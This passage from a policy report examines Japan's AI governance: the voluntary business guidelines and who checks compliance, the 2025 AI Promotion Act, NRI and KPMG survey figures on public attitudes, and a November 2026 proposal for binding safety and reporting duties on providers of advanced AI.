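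Two later changes would increase the risks. If the bank uses AI output to help assess loan applicants, it should notify them, have a person make a reasoned judgement, and explain the result on request. If the chatbot can block a lost card or change an address, it becomes an agent. Yamaguchi warned about part of this problem in 2023, when he wrote that ChatGPT's new plug-ins would allow attackers to direct its searches to particular websites. But he gave no advice on what an AI system should be allowed to do without permission, and the guidelines contain little on this either.

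Russo and Choi's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) covers 31 organisations that reported to the OECD. Of these, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and connected systems an agent can reach. The bank would need that kind of assessment because a language model is far more dangerous with write access to customer accounts.

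### Who checks?

The main objection to these voluntary rules is that nobody checks whether organisations follow them. The guidelines are soft law, and MIC and METI do not inspect companies for compliance. The Hiroshima reports are written by the organisations themselves. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD does not endorse or certify organisations by listing them as participants. Organisations with something to hide can also choose not to take part.

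Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that customers, contracts and sector regulators do the checking. There is little evidence that customers do. The American software company Salesforce presents reporting as a commercial advantage in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, but Salesforce is itself a participant and sells to businesses, which can demand documents from a supplier in a way that somebody asking a chatbot about bank charges can't. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry warn that a company may lose business if society finds its efforts inadequate, but this check presumably works only if the public learns of the shortcomings.

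Contracts are stronger than voluntary rules because courts can enforce them. The guidelines encourage companies to divide responsibilities by contract, and a bank can write a duty to keep logs or report incidents into its agreement with a vendor. Large banks can insist on such terms, but a small bank that buys a standard service from a global developer will mostly have to accept the developer's terms.

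The point about sector regulators is the best part of the reply, at least for banks. Japan's Financial Services Agency can order a bank to improve its operations whether or not the fault lies in an AI system, and the data protection authority can act if the chatbot leaks personal information. The annex describes a case in which a financial regulator investigated a credit card after reports that women received lower limits than men with the same income, and the company could not explain how its algorithm worked. But the investigation began only after customers complained, and many businesses that use AI have no supervisor comparable to a bank's.

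The voluntary system is therefore most credible where binding law already backs it. In 2023 Yamaguchi called for Japan to have its own AI legislation as well as guidelines, and expected government agencies to evaluate generative AI services. He did not say whether the law should carry penalties.

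## The AI Promotion Act, public trust and the proposal for binding duties

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, nineteen months after Yamaguchi called for Japanese AI legislation. The Act has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. It mostly organises the government's own work and requires very little of companies. NRI published a survey of Japanese attitudes to AI in the month the bill went to parliament, but the survey did not cover opinions on regulation.

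### What the Act provides

The government formed an AI Strategy Council in May 2023 and a study group on AI rules in August 2024. The study group published its interim report that December. According to Jiji Press (2024), in *AI事業者協力へ法整備*, the group wanted legal regulation only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily. It also wanted a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information, so that officials could investigate serious problems. The Cabinet sent a bill of 28 articles to parliament on 28 February 2025, according to Fukuoka (2025) in *AI新法を読み解く*.

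The Act's purpose is to improve people's lives and develop the economy, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*. The Act creates an AI headquarters chaired by the Prime Minister, with every cabinet minister as a member. The government must draw up a basic plan for AI (Article 18) and a guideline, in line with international norms, on proper development and use (Article 13). Other provisions cover research, training, education and shared facilities such as data centres.

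Article 7 requires companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with national and local government measures. One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), in *日本の AI 法制*, considers it the only article that in substance addresses companies. Article 7 is worded as a duty but, like the rest of the Act, carries no penalty.

The state's main tool is Article 16, the legal basis for the fact-finding and case analysis in the agile cycle. Officials can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". If a recruitment service's software kept rejecting women, the government could study the case, advise the company on how to correct the software and warn others about the same fault. Under the Act, it could not fine the company or force it to hand over data, although other laws might apply.

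A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international and social changes, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The November 2026 proposal arose from this provision.

### The guideline and the basic plans

The headquarters adopted the guideline on 19 December 2025, and the Cabinet approved the first basic plan four days later. Tsuda and Fujii (2026), in *AI関連制度整備の世界的潮流*, describe the Act, the guideline and the plan as the three pillars of national AI strategy. The plan had three principles: to promote innovation while dealing with risks, to respond in an agile way, and to treat domestic and international policy as one. Its theme was that Japan should be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

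The second plan followed on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first. It promised an "active and continuous" review of the system, including the Act itself. A working group on changes to the Act was meeting by October, which suggests the promise was more than a routine reference to agile governance, under which rules are revised regularly.

One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies that the lack of penalties does not mean they can do nothing, because the guideline and the AI Guidelines for Business set out what the state expects of them. This is fair business advice, and it also means that most of Japan's AI policy is still soft law.

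### The figures behind the bill

The government gave two reasons for the Act: Japan was behind in AI, and many people were uneasy about it. The Cabinet Office's summary of the bill (2025) supported both with international comparisons. Its figures on AI use come from a communications ministry survey, and those on regulation come from *Trust in AI*, a 2023 global study by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG.

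| Share of respondents | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies that use generative AI in their work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| Think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |
| Think people can use AI safely under current rules and laws | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |

Of the four countries, Japan had the highest demand for regulation and the least confidence in existing rules. The government had these figures when it proposed a law that regulates hardly anyone, which seems a little odd. The summary's case for the bill was that Japan needed a new law alongside its criminal code and sector laws to promote innovation and deal with risks, not that the bill met the demand for regulation.

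### NRI's survey

Nomura Research Institute's *アンケートから見る日本人のAI受容度と将来的なAI浸透の展望* (2025) describes an online survey of 2,073 people. NRI ran the survey from 7 to 9 October 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population by sex and ten-year age group. Two NRI consultants, Hiroki Ito and Rana Katayose, presented the survey to the press on 5 February 2025.

The Japanese slides give the respondents' age range as 15 to 69, but an English interview with the two consultants, which Nomura Research Institute also published, gives it as 15 to 79. The Japanese figure is right, because the slides' six age groups, from teenagers to people in their sixties, add up to the full sample of 2,073. Since the survey was online and had no respondents aged 70 or over, it probably makes the Japanese public look more familiar with AI than it is.

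Even so, familiarity with generative AI was low. Nine per cent used it daily, 19 per cent had used it but not regularly, and 25 per cent understood it but had never tried it. The remaining 48 per cent had either heard of it without understanding it or never heard of it. Twenty-two per cent of teenagers used it daily, compared with 3 per cent of people in their sixties.

NRI then asked about AI use in 25 everyday settings. In eleven, the respondent would use AI, for instance to choose a restaurant or drive a car. In the other fourteen, a business or public body would use it to serve the respondent or a family member. Respondents could choose from four answers: no AI at all; AI information as a reference, alongside information people gather themselves; AI collects the information and a person decides; or AI decides and acts by itself. The slides give results for the most and least popular settings,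 including these five.

| Setting | Who uses the AI | AI may act by itself | No AI at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housework | Respondent | 14% | 34% |
| Driving a car | Respondent | 12% | 35% |
| Childcare | Respondent | 3% | 46% |
| City hall counter | Service provider | 12% | 22% |
| Medical examination | Service provider | 5% | 29% |

Nomura Research Institute named housework, driving and city hall counters as the settings where acceptance of AI was furthest advanced. These settings did have the largest shares of people who would let AI act by itself. But more people rejected AI outright for housework and driving than for medical examinations, so the ranking depends on which of these shares is used. The answers are also not quite comparable, because refusing to use a tool is easier than refusing a doctor who uses one. The institute reported that 20 to 30 per cent of people wanted no AI in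 a given setting, which is too low for some settings. The share was between 30 and 46 per cent in the six charted settings where respondents would use AI themselves.

Across the settings, 52 per cent of people who had never heard of generative AI did not want it used, compared with 16 per cent of daily users. The consultants concluded that better understanding would lower resistance. It might, but people who dislike AI also have less reason to try it, and a survey taken at one point in time can't separate the two effects.

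People who chose either of the two more cautious answers could give several reasons. Distrust of AI's accuracy was the most common reason overall. Many were unsure who would be responsible if something went wrong in medical and nursing care (37 per cent), public administration (33 per cent), finance and transport (both about 32 per cent), but far fewer gave this reason for housework (16 per cent). For hotels and restaurants, nearly a third said that being served by a person was part of what they were paying for. Concern about giving away information was most common in finance, at 21.5 per cent.

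Thirty-nine per cent of respondents would fully or partly trust the statements of an AI that imitates a great historical figure, though this is a rather odd measure of trust in AI generally. Sixty-one per cent thought humans could control AI, and 46 per cent thought it had a will. NRI defined "will" as acting autonomously without human instructions, so those who said yes did not necessarily believe that AI is conscious.

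### Adoption and advice to businesses

NRI was mainly interested in how AI might spread. It expected Japan to be short of up to 1.57 million workers in an average month, and saw AI as a way to maintain services. It used the history of mobile phones and digital cameras to identify three barriers a new technology must overcome. The technology must be easy to obtain, change people's idea of how things are done, and become more useful as others adopt it. NRI thought generative AI had already overcome the first.

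NRI's consultants sorted activities by the physical or mental effort they demand and the amount of human contact they involve. They expected AI to spread most in tiring work that needs little contact, such as housework, driving and reading medical images. Ordinary restaurants and public paperwork would come next. Expensive restaurants would be harder, and childcare and medical treatment were placed in the group that would not use AI. The scheme has no dates or probabilities, and it is better read as a way to think about markets than as a forecast.

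Nomura Research Institute advised businesses to start from a problem that customers have, not from what AI can do, and to find a service attractive enough to change habits. It also advised companies to reassure customers at first that a person is properly involved, citing a foreign experiment in which people rated paintings higher when the label said a human had made them. The experiment is weak support for advice about clinics or city halls, where a person is useful for catching mistakes as well as for reassurance.

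### Which survey bears on regulation

KPMG asked about regulation and NRI did not, so only KPMG's figures are evidence of public support for it. They show that many Japanese people liked the idea, but not whether they wanted a licensing system, fines, a clearer liability law or just firmer guidelines, or what they would give up in exchange. KPMG published the figures before the first AI Guidelines for Business came out in April 2024, so they do not measure opinion of those guidelines. The 13 per cent figure also does not mean that the other 87 per cent thought the rules inadequate, since some may have had no opinion.

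NRI's survey is more useful for showing what worries people, and where, than what regulation they want. A parent who wants no AI in childcare has not asked for a ban, and someone happy with a robot vacuum cleaner may still want strict rules for hospitals. But the answers about responsibility point to the specific legal question of who pays when an AI system causes harm. The consultants similarly concluded that it is important to design systems that make clear who is responsible in medicine, public administration and finance. They did not say whether they meant legislation, contracts or companies' own procedures.

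### The November 2026 proposal

The working group's seven members include law professors, practising lawyers, the head of an AI company and a Keidanren representative. It first met on 28 October 2026. At its second meeting, on 11 November, officials presented four elements for a revised law: a duty to take safety measures, reports to the state, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. An outline dated 18 November split the reporting element in two and added a larger role for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which tests models.

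日本時事新聞 reports that the outline rules out regulating AI development or use as such and leaves the policy of promotion unchanged. Binding rules would apply only to powerful AI and only to three risks: cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and unexpected behaviour by an AI system that seriously disrupts society. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else.

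A provider would be covered if its AI could play a central part in such harm and was used to a certain extent in Japan, wherever the company is based. The outline sets no threshold for either condition. As 日本時事新聞 notes, California and some other American states define a frontier model by 10^26 computing operations in training, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A member of the working group objected that the computing power needed will fall over time and said Japan should measure abilities as well. That seems right, though a company can count its computing operations in advance more easily than it can predict a test result.

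For a company that is covered, the process would run as follows:

1. The provider takes measures to keep its AI safe.
2. It reports serious harm and answers the state's requests for information.
3. If the measures look inadequate, the state recommends changes.
4. If the company does not make them, the state can order it to.
5. Penalties follow if it withholds the reports or disobeys the order.

The outline calls these penalties indirect because weak safety measures would not themselves be punishable. It is not quite consistent about when the penalties would apply. Its list of provisions attaches them to reporting duties and orders, but its discussion also mentions companies that ignore a recommendation.

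On 27 November the AI strategy panel set out the bill. Jiji Press reported that it would oblige providers of advanced AI services, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, to take measures against cyberattacks. It also reported that the government wanted to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament. The only figures for the penalties come from Faisal (2026), *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, on a small technology news site. The article reports fines of up to 100 million yen for disobeying orders and up to a year in prison for individuals, along with on-site inspections. Faisal expects the bill in the ordinary parliamentary session of 2027. No later step on the bill is known as of 5 December 2026.

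If the figure is right, the maximum fine of 100 million yen would be about one twenty-fifth of the EU's fixed sum of 15 million euros for providers of general-purpose models, and the EU can fine large companies more. A fine of 100 million yen would hardly affect a big American developer. Faisal adds that the government could publicly name companies that do not comply, which might hurt them more.

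### The case for and against

Supporters of binding duties can point to companies that, according to the outline, did not cooperate with government investigations under Article 16. This is the best argument for a binding power to demand reports, though the outline doesn't name the companies or say what officials had asked. Article 16 is also written for cases where someone's rights have already been infringed, which is too late for a model that could help a terrorist build a weapon. Sector laws mostly govern the use of AI, so they leave a gap while companies are developing and testing models.

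Some in the industry also support binding duties. Six companies gave evidence on 11 November, and 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient. It supported clear rules for developers of the most advanced models, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also asked that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards any legal duty, which would spare companies from writing the same report twice. Anthropic can meet such requirements more easily than a small Japanese developer, so it has an interest in supporting them.

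Google opposed rigid rules and any duties that apply before release. It wanted incident reports limited to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. That would reduce paperwork, but officials would learn little from near misses, which often reveal a problem before it causes serious damage. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the government to protect trade secrets and to make the rules work equally for foreign services. Otherwise the rules would burden companies in Japan but not their competitors abroad.

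Enforcement abroad is the hardest of these problems. The outline says that foreign providers should naturally be covered, but a Japanese order would have little effect on a company with no staff or assets in Japan. Enforcement is even more difficult for models with public weights, because anybody can run a copy and the original developer may be unknown. Members of the working group raised both points and warned that companies unsure whether the law covers them might hold back from using AI.

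On balance, the reporting duty looks well justified. The safety duty is harder to judge without a threshold or a description of adequate measures. Its effectiveness will also depend on officials who can recognise weak safeguards, because penalties come late in the process. Ichikawa doubted in 2025 that the state had enough such officials, and the larger role for the AI Safety Institute will help only if the institute gets the staff it needs.

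### NRI's arguments and the proposal

A limited search found no column by NRI economist Takahide Kiuchi on the Act or on the choice between promotion and regulation. The arguments that the proposal affects come from NRI's other work.

The proposal fits Yamaguchi's 2023 position fairly well, because the bill could bring the government evaluations he expected, at least for the most powerful AI services. It would do less for the companies he was advising. A firm that builds another company's AI into its own service would probably not face the full duties, since the outline leaves it to the original provider to make the AI safe. NRI may well be in this position with its financial platform, which it planned to run on Cohere's model. Such firms would still have to deal with leaks, wrong answers and careless employees themselves.

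NRI's 2022 survey for METI treated forced disclosure of source code as a serious risk for Japanese companies in Europe. Japan is now considering powers to demand information from foreign developers. The November outline includes a commitment to take account of trade secrets but does not specify whether a request could extend to source code. Foreign companies may well raise the same objection that Keidanren made to the EU.

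The bill would do little to address the concern about responsibility that Ito and Katayose reported in February 2025. A duty to prevent cyberattacks does not determine who compensates the customer if an AI system misreads a scan or orders the wrong shares. A separate Digital Agency panel began work on liability for AI agents on 24 November, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the work will continue into 2027.
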